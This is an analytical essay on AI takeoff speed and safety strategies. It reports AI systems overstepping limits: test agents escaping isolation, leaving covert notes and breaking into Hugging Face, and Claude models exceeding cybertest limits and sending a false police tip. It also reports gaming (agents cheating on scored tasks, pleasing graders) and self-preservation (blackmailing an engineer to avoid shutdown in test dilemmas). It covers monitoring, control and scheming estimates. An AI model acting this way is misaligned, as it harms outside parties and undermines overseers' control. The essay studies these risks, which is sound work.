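The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some found correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. Their best method still worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics and coding tasks, but another good one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a much larger production model,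 Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user, in small language models without noticeably damaging the models' general abilities. The agents' best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

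For seven of the faults, the team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that people may not need to supply the ideas for this kind of problem.

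Both studies gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. One question, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The original authors then reviewed the results as if they were submissions to a leading AI conference.

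The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with human help only for a software bug and similar practical matters. This was better than expected, because 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly lacked judgement. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal was useful. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

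Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Together, the three studies suggest that AI can already greatly speed up safety research when people can measure success. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good measurements will become the main bottleneck. People would still have to do this work, which requires much of the judgement that the agents in the third study lacked.

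### One ability behind both

A software intelligence explosion requires AI that is very good at research. If that AI is also good at safety research, the same ability that makes takeoff fast would give developers the help they need to keep up. AI that is too weak at research to help much with safety is probably also too weak to set off an explosion. The hope of getting AI to help with safety research therefore depends less on a slow takeoff than it first appears.

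Carlsmith worries, though, that AI will learn to automate capability research long before it can automate safety research. If companies can make AI much more capable just by improving measurable scores, an intelligence explosion could start while AI systems still have poor judgement about open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. In Epoch AI's test, recent models failed to invent a training method as good as a human one, which suggests that capability research needs some open-ended research too.

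Progress on safety also depends on how companies divide their AIs' work between safety and capabilities research. An AI that is equally good at both doesn't advance safety if its owner uses it only to build the next model.

### Two months of very fast research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how much safety work AI could do in a short takeoff. He imagines a company whose AIs are better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, though not wildly superhuman. The AIs also try hard to do the right thing on tasks that nobody can easily check. The company spends 20 per cent of its resources on safety and the rest on making AI more capable.

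Greenblatt guesses that these AIs would supply about 3 million years of labour per year, each working at 50 times human speed. In two months, the fifth of them working on safety would put in about 100,000 years of labour, with each AI doing more than eight years of work. Greenblatt thinks the company would probably still be safe after further progress made its AIs as productive as if they worked five times faster. Another two months at that level would add 500,000 years of labour. He argues that anyone who still expects disaster has to believe either that takeoff is very fast or that alignment is very difficult.

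Greenblatt's estimate partly answers the objection about elapsed time, because an AI that thinks 50 times faster can do years of thinking in a couple of months. It can't run years of experiments in that time unless the experiments speed up too, and he acknowledges that each AI would have little computing power for them. Human reviewers would also struggle. If each of the first 100,000 years of labour ended in one report, a staff of 500 would have to judge about five reports per person every working day.

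The company could trust its AIs to check each other's reports, but only because Greenblatt assumes they are already well aligned. His opponent in the debate thought this was nearly circular. Greenblatt replied that the hard part might then be aligning AIs at roughly human level, which developers can study and correct over several attempts. He put the chance that such AIs would scheme by default at around 40 per cent, and doubted companies would align them well enough without extra effort.

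AI-assisted safety research therefore depends on iterative alignment having worked at least once, on the first generation of AI helpers. Greenblatt's opponent also said he wasn't committed to a fast takeoff. He expected safety research to remain at a disadvantage at any pace of progress, so a longer takeoff wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### An AI that could build superintelligence instead

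Byrnes expects the plan to fail because any brain-like AI able to help with alignment will find inventing superintelligence easier. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the last step to superintelligence would by then take only a bit more trial and error, whereas alignment would still need difficult conceptual work and foresight about problems nobody has met before.

Suppose the last step takes 30 years of labour and making it safe takes 3,000. Thirty years is the top of Byrnes's range for getting all the way from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. With Greenblatt's split, the AIs would have put only 7.5 years of labour into safety by the time they finished the capability work. To finish both at the same time, the company would have to give safety 99 per cent of the AI labour. Faster AIs wouldn't help, because both kinds of work would speed up together.

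In this case, the problem is that little work separates a useful helper from a superintelligence, which also makes the takeoff short. A company could in principle keep its helper away from capability research for years, but Byrnes expects others to find the same easy path to superintelligence. Greenblatt's calculation assumes the path is long enough for a fifth of the labour to achieve something useful along the way.

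Byrnes's objection applies to help from brain-like AI, and he is happy for researchers to use language models as ordinary tools. The agents that beat human researchers on measurable safety problems were already more than ordinary tools, since they chose and tested their own ideas. If language models also learn to do open-ended research, they could prepare for brain-like AI before anyone builds it.

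They would have no such AI to experiment on, though, so much of the preparation would have to be conceptual research, which people find hardest to check. Byrnes has started this research without waiting for them, by studying the brain for clues about how such an AI would behave.

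## Whether warning signs come in time to be acted on

Developers and governments may make little use of safety research until something has visibly gone wrong. The third hope is that a small failure will come early and that people will respond before a larger one. AI companies had several such failures in 2026 and published many of the dates, so the response times can be measured.

### From failure to action

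For a warning sign to prevent a disaster, six things have to happen:

1. An AI system fails in a way that does limited harm.
2. Somebody notices.
3. The news reaches people who could do something about it.
4. Investigators blame the right cause.
5. Their findings persuade people with power.
6. Those people act, and the action takes effect before a more dangerous system exists.

The faster AI is advancing, the more a delay matters. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance about as much during a two-month delay as it now does in 20 months. The invented company, which releases a new system every two weeks, would release four more in that time, the last about twice as capable as the one that failed.

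Delays also add up. If AI progress is ten times as fast as today's and all six steps take six months in total, AI advances in that time by five years' worth of today's progress. Suppose that AI helps people notice, report and diagnose failures, and cuts those steps from three months to nine days. If persuading people and acting still take three months, AI advances by 33 months' worth of today's progress before the response is complete.

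### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers elsewhere.

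The first traces date from 12 May, when an agent left a note for others on a system that wasn't meant for communication. In late May, an internal team noticed such notes and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team closed some of the holes and let testing resume, but the leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

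The agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. The platform announced on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own.

OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to get from the first sighting to an effective alarm, and publicly admitted the problem two days later. Its staff had noticed the problem fairly quickly, but the news didn't reach the right people, and those who did respond took it for an ordinary security fault. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

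OpenAI then made expensive changes. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in many more tests and training runs. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

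These changes make the early steps much faster. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have given a team that follows the 30-minute rule enough time to act, but it would not have helped if staff had dismissed the alert, as they did in June.

People still disagree about the cause. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames poor governance. OpenAI's findings partly support this. The tests ran without many of the safeguards that customers' models have, and in a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training. A company that blamed only the missing safeguards could restore them in days, but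 its models would still have the tendency the next time someone turned the safeguards off.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that within nine days Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached outside systems. This supports the hope that warnings will come in time to be acted on, since one company's warning exposed failures at another.

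But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the earlier search missed. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent AI evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as severe. A person spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million would need more than 75 working years, so AI can help people notice failures faster, at least when they know what to look for.

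Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it stressed that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September it had concluded that the models' actions were misaligned. In one experiment, researchers altered a record of Claude Mythos 5's actions by adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. The second explanation came 41 days after the first. If Anthropic had settled for the first, it could have fixed the connection without changing the model.

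On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 80 days after the institute's report.

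### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted forms it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and got around the obstacle instead of stopping.

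In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might know something about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

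Because the website had marked the tip as spam, no detective wasted time on it, but nobody at the police department noticed that an AI had written it either. This is a general problem with relying on small failures as warnings, because the less harm a failure does, the less reason anyone outside the company has to look into it.

Afterwards Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It was also changing Claude's training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Cutting off access prevents accidents immediately, but only the change in training could make Claude behave better once access returns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another precaution, a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly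 reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The US government reacted quickly too. Anthropic had briefed the White House, and by the day after the report came out, the White House had directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). That directive was relatively easy to give, since the companies also want their systems to be secure. Ordering them to stop training a profitable model would be much harder.

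### What reporting deadlines can speed up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The figures below compare these deadlines with the delays in the 2026 cases, not all of which would have counted as critical under either law.

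| Delay | Calendar time | Progress lost at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first sighting to its effective alert | Nearly 8 weeks | About 18 months |
| That alert to OpenAI's public admission | 2 days | 20 days |
| Anthropic's January incident to its discovery | About 7 months | Nearly 6 years |
| Anthropic's first explanation to its second | 41 days | Over 13 months |
| False tip to the police being told | 81 days | About 27 months |
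| OpenAI's admission to a subpoena from Alabama | About 5 weeks | About 1 year |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 5 months |
| New York's reporting deadline | 3 days | 1 month |

New York requires developers to report incidents 12 days sooner than California does, which amounts to four months of progress at the faster pace. The earlier deadline is useful, but in both states it is counted from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law would have shortened the seven months it took Anthropic to discover the January case. A deadline also doesn't ensure that anyone will understand the report or act on it.

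Much of the danger in a software intelligence explosion would come from systems that companies use internally before release. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is advancing, and any incidents involving internal systems. Governments could then see an explosion beginning without waiting for an accident.

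### No warning, or no time to respond

A sudden jump and a fast continuous takeoff would both keep warning signs from coming in time to be acted on, but for different reasons. After a jump, the first system capable of a certain kind of harm may also be capable of a catastrophe, so no smaller failure would come first as a warning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this possibility among the limitations of its safety case, acknowledging that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

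In a fast but continuous takeoff, the smaller failures do occur. Suppose the invented company's system at 100 causes an incident, and the response and the takeoff each take six months. The company's best system will already be past 1,000 when the remedy arrives, even if everyone recognized the warning and did their best.

Faster monitoring, reporting and lawmaking would help in the second case but hardly at all in the first. Before a jump, the only useful response is to prepare for dangers that current systems don't show, as OpenAI says it once did with GPT-2. Even then, earlier systems might provide some warning. If the system at 60 had broken into another company's computers, the laboratory that jumped from 60 to 200 might have secured its test environment before building the next one, though the same precautions might not contain a system at 200.

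The time available also depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack fairly well in computer security, where AI can speed up both. Biology could be worse. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A warning about an engineered virus could therefore leave enough time to design a vaccine but not enough to manufacture it.

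Since ordinary policymaking would be too slow for an explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence arrives. US drug regulation offers some precedent. A bill to tighten it had been before Congress for more than a year when the press reported, in July 1962, how narrowly the country had avoided the birth defects that the drug thalidomide had caused in Europe. The bill became law that October. Congress could act within three months because it already had a bill to pass, but at ten times today's pace, two and a half years' worth of AI progress would still happen in that time.

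### Whether people would act on a warning

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that even a warning that comes early enough can be wasted. His main evidence was the response to COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments didn't respond by banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought this should have been a much easier case than AI, because governments fund much of the research themselves and few businesses depend on it. Companies have an enormous financial interest in developing AI, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

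In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the US government paused federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. This suggests that a disaster can change policy, but a response that slow would be of little use in a takeoff lasting a year or two. The comparison is also imperfect, because scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic had anything to do with a laboratory, whereas the culprit in the Hugging Face break-in was known within days.

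Optimists expect people to do better with AI. Shah, for example, relied on warning signs that machine learning researchers wouldn't ignore, and the events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted delays to its own research, although nobody had died and no law had forced it to stop. Anthropic searched its records because of a rival's failure. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted much more, including $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

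These responses suggest that Soares was too pessimistic about companies, or at least about how they respond to embarrassing failures with an obvious technical fix. They are much weaker evidence that a warning would slow AI development for long. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra but published its system card only six weeks after admitting responsibility for the break-in. Some company leaders and staff have called for a slower pace, but most of the measures that followed the incidents let development continue with better monitoring. The warnings worked if better monitoring is all that's needed, but if alignment is as hard as Soares believes, the companies should have stopped development instead of learning to continue it more safely.

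People can also get used to warnings. When Anthropic disclosed its first incidents in July, Fortune already noted that the story might sound familiar. By October, the Associated Press introduced the false police tip as the latest example of AI models behaving in unintended ways. Regular reports can keep pressure on companies to improve, but they can also lead readers to think that such incidents happen every month and never amount to much.

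Small steps could make warning signs easier to overlook. If each incident is 20 per cent more serious than the one before, the fourteenth is more than ten times as serious as the first, yet no single incident stands out. Gradual change suits iterative alignment, but the public and its representatives might respond better to one sudden, frightening failure, provided they survived it and had time to act.

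## Routes that do not need progress to be slow by default

Iterative alignment, AI-assisted safety research and warning signs all need time, small steps or both, but some other routes to a good outcome might not. Alignment might carry over to much stronger systems with little correction, or a careful developer might handle a sudden jump well. People might also slow AI down on purpose, which would make its default speed matter less.

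### Training that carries over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then trained this behaviour out of Claude, and which kinds of training also worked in situations very different from the training examples.

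Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario became public. The tests tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, it did so 22 per cent of the time.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In the best examples, a user asked for advice about a dilemma, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

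| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI refuses similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI refuses and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the direct approach's best result with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model gave in 19 per cent of the time.

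In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results give reason to hope that alignment will generalize. A model trained only on giving advice behaved better when it had to act for itself, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

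But the models faced a new situation, not a large increase in their own abilities. After a sudden jump, a training method developed on weak systems would have to work the first time on a much stronger one. Kutasov and colleagues have seen no sign that their methods become less effective as models improve, but they say this could happen, and they have no systematic evidence on the question. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that they can keep working through a series of ordinary improvements when people check each one.

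The largest step anyone has tested in a comparable study is fairly small. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but these were all small language models, and a model with 4.7 times as many parameters is not 4.7 times as capable.

The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' persistence test was also unusually favorable, because its tasks were meant to make the model harmless. A software intelligence explosion would probably involve a lot of training for capabilities, which Højmark and colleagues found made o3 more inclined to please its grader. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

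Even a 1 per cent failure rate would be far too high for some purposes. If a million copies of an AI each had one chance to seize something they shouldn't, about 10,000 would seize it.

### "Often generalizes poorly"

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, was more pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

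This is consistent with the earlier paper. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best, but they also found that the most natural method, training directly on temptations like those in the tests, worked poorly in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Developers who tested Sonnet 4.5 only for blackmail would have thought they had solved the problem.

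The incidents of 2026 support Lindsey's assessment. Claude Mythos 5 came after Anthropic had adopted the better methods, but it still went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test.

A related experiment suggests why generalization is hard to predict. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This is encouraging because it means developers can influence how alignment training generalizes. But it also means that good behaviour on the training examples is compatible with more than one set of values, and the difference may only show in a situation nobody has tested.

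Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that good behaviour today is weak evidence about the hardest cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". If forced to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want. But he is still very worried about future systems.

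If alignment training carried over reliably, even a discontinuous takeoff might go well. Current research makes this more plausible than it seemed when models were blackmailing fictional engineers in tests, but it is far from showing that a method would keep working through a fivefold jump in capability without correction.

### A careful developer with a lead

If alignment doesn't carry over by itself, a developer that makes a sudden jump could still stop and work on the problem before anyone else catches up. Karnofsky thinks we might avoid an AI takeover even without much competence, but he has also described how a competent response could go, in one success story for a gradual takeoff and another for a more discontinuous one. Both rely on a leading AI lab and an organization that sets and monitors safety standards making a lot of good choices.

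Karnofsky's *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* calls the lab Magma and the monitoring organization IAIA. It describes IAIA in less detail because nothing quite like it exists. It also leaves open how the two should divide their efforts among possible activities, because that depends too much on the details of the situation.

Magma's leaders know that transformative AI is near before they have it, but the leaders of a real laboratory might not, especially if they had found a new training method by accident. The hypothetical laboratory whose systems went from 60 to 200 would first have to realize what it had made. It would then have to hold the system back while studying it, stop others from copying the method, and use its lead to make the world safer before rivals caught up.

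Suppose the laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of these four decisions right. If the chances are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of getting all four right. A laboratory that is careful about one decision will probably be careful about the others, so the combined chance would be higher. If the laboratory gets the first three right but fails to make the world safer, the danger returns as soon as a second laboratory makes the same jump on its own.

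The obvious objection is that everything depends on one organization choosing well, when it would have strong commercial incentives to choose badly and nobody else could correct its mistakes. Karnofsky seems to take this seriously, since he went on to argue that such stories are not our only hope. In his view, most successful human projects look messy up close, and society could still avoid catastrophe with flawed safeguards and some luck. It would need more luck after a jump in AI capabilities, however, because it would have no safe human-level AI to help.

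The length of the lead also matters. With a nine-month lead, the laboratory has time for three rounds of correction lasting three months each. But if it believes a rival is only three months behind, it will stop after one round, even if its lead is actually longer.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a leading developer who deliberately goes slowly would gain a few extra months at best, because brain-like AI would be so cheap that rivals could soon repeat the discovery. If AI needs enormous data centres, a lead could last longer, and governments could do more to protect that lead.

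### The campaign to slow down

By 2026, many people at the leading AI companies no longer wanted to rely on one careful developer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the speed of AI progress since the summer had helped convince him that preventing risks would take more time. He added that progress would "still seem fast" after the slowdown he had in mind.

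He doesn't want to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He proposes legislation based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in more detail:

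- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
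- Further rules would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a waiting period during which a company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time.

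### What a waiting period would do

The difference between 14 and 90 days matters most late in an intelligence explosion. The table assumes that AI does all the research, the first new model takes 12 weeks to build, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. It adds a wait before each step and assumes the company makes no useful progress while waiting.

| Wait | First step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
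|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 6 days | 10 months |
| 14 days | 14 weeks | 20 days | 15 months |
| 60 days | 21 weeks | 66 days | 30 months |
| 90 days | 25 weeks | 96 days | 40 months |

A two-week wait barely lengthens the first step but makes the tenth more than three times as long. No step can be shorter than the wait, however quickly AI learns to do research. If a round of correction takes three months, a 90-day wait allows time for one at every step, a 60-day wait allows time for one at each of the first four steps, and a 14-day wait does so only at the first.

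These figures overstate the effect, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. The rule could also be easy to avoid. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

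A waiting period also doesn't limit the size of the steps. It would stop a system at 200 from immediately helping to build its successor, but it wouldn't make the laboratory build a system at 100 first.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is decent evidence that even a short delay can be useful when people know what to do with it. Computer security is an easier test than alignment, though, because staff can usually tell when they have fixed a vulnerability.

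Anthropic may soon need longer delays. In November, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that continues, a six-week delay will mean giving up almost twelve weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic, which also went public in November, will find it harder to justify to investors. The company chose a 14-day delay although its chief executive recommends at least 60 days, which suggests that a careful developer feels able to do little alone.

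### Who sets the pace

Amodei agrees that companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. He argues that even if most of them are careful, one that isn't would be enough to put the public at risk, so he wants rules that bind all of them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that a large company is asking for rules that would serve its own interests, usually by burdening smaller competitors. This is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Anthropic can easily afford audits and embedded evaluators, which might be a serious expense for a new company. But a waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model to deploy.

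Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race between unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to entrusting Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, with so much power, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. This objection concerns who should limit the pace of development, and doesn't weaken the case for a limit. Even if both critics are right about Anthropic's interests, a 90-day wait could still give developers time to correct their models.

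Passing a law would take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one of the experts Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Another thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety.

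An American slowdown might also let China catch up. Amodei hopes to prevent this by blocking China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, improving security and cracking down on the copying of American models. In effect, he wants to lengthen America's lead so that American companies can use some of that time to work on safety.

That plan would be much less useful against the kind of AI Byrnes expects, because export controls can't keep gaming graphics cards out of everyone's hands. He also warns that a campaign against large language models could backfire, because researchers pursuing a different kind of AI can agree that language models are dangerous and present their own work as the safer alternative. Some already do, and he thinks they are sincere, but he considers their research the most dangerous of all. A slowdown aimed only at today's leading companies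 could therefore make a continuous takeoff slower without helping to prevent a sudden one.

### Building AI sooner to slow takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that developing AGI sooner might be the best way to get a slow takeoff. His main technical reason was "compute overhang", the computing power already available when someone learns how to use it much better. With a large overhang, the first AGI can immediately run as a huge number of copies, whereas with little spare computing power, progress will have to wait for new chips.

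Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If AGI arrives five years later, there will be 32 times as many chips to run it on. The world gets five extra years before takeoff, but the takeoff may be much shorter.

People who find this persuasive usually add that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to something they can see. They also argue that coordination is easier while only a few companies, mostly Western and at least somewhat worried about the risks, are at the frontier. One participant in the debate guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months. If so, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it.

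One objection is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If capability jumps when somebody finds a better algorithm, hurrying won't prevent the jump and will leave less time to prepare for it. Companies that hurry also tend to attract investment, much of which they spend on chips, so an attempt to use up the overhang could easily enlarge it.

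People could also slow chip production along with AI development, so that no overhang builds up. Restraining chip production might be easier than restraining software, because chips come from a fragile supply chain with relatively few important companies. The overhang argument is strongest against a long pause in training during which chip production continues as before.

This argument has little force against Amodei's waiting period. If the number of chips doubles every year, it grows by 12 to 19 per cent in 60 to 90 days, and companies would keep using their chips throughout. The argument also shouldn't persuade anyone who agrees with Byrnes. He expects the chips that already exist when brain-like AI arrives to be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, so a little less hardware would make hardly any difference.

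### When warnings change the speed

If people can slow AI down, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how they respond to warning signs.

In 2026, warnings affected the pace of progress in at least one case, when OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear whether a warning led to Anthropic's delay. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it, but he had told CBS News in September that the exponential growth of AI was itself a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign…"* (2026). By that account, fast progress can help to slow itself down.

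People still need enough time to respond to the first warning. Suppose takeoff would last 12 months without intervention, a serious warning comes a quarter of the way through, and governments then need three months to agree on measures that halve the pace. The measures start after six months, the remaining six months' worth of progress takes 12 months, and takeoff lasts 18 months. If takeoff would last only four months without intervention, the warning comes after one month and the measures start just as takeoff ends, too late to slow it.

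In the second case, if governments had prepared measures they could activate in two weeks, the four-month takeoff would last six and a half months. Progress therefore has to be slow enough for people to start slowing it further, but the better prepared they are, the faster it can be.

This makes it harder to say what causes a good outcome. If most of the futures that go well have slow takeoffs, slowness might not be the only reason they go well, because a society that takes warnings seriously would be more likely both to slow AI down and to use the extra time well.

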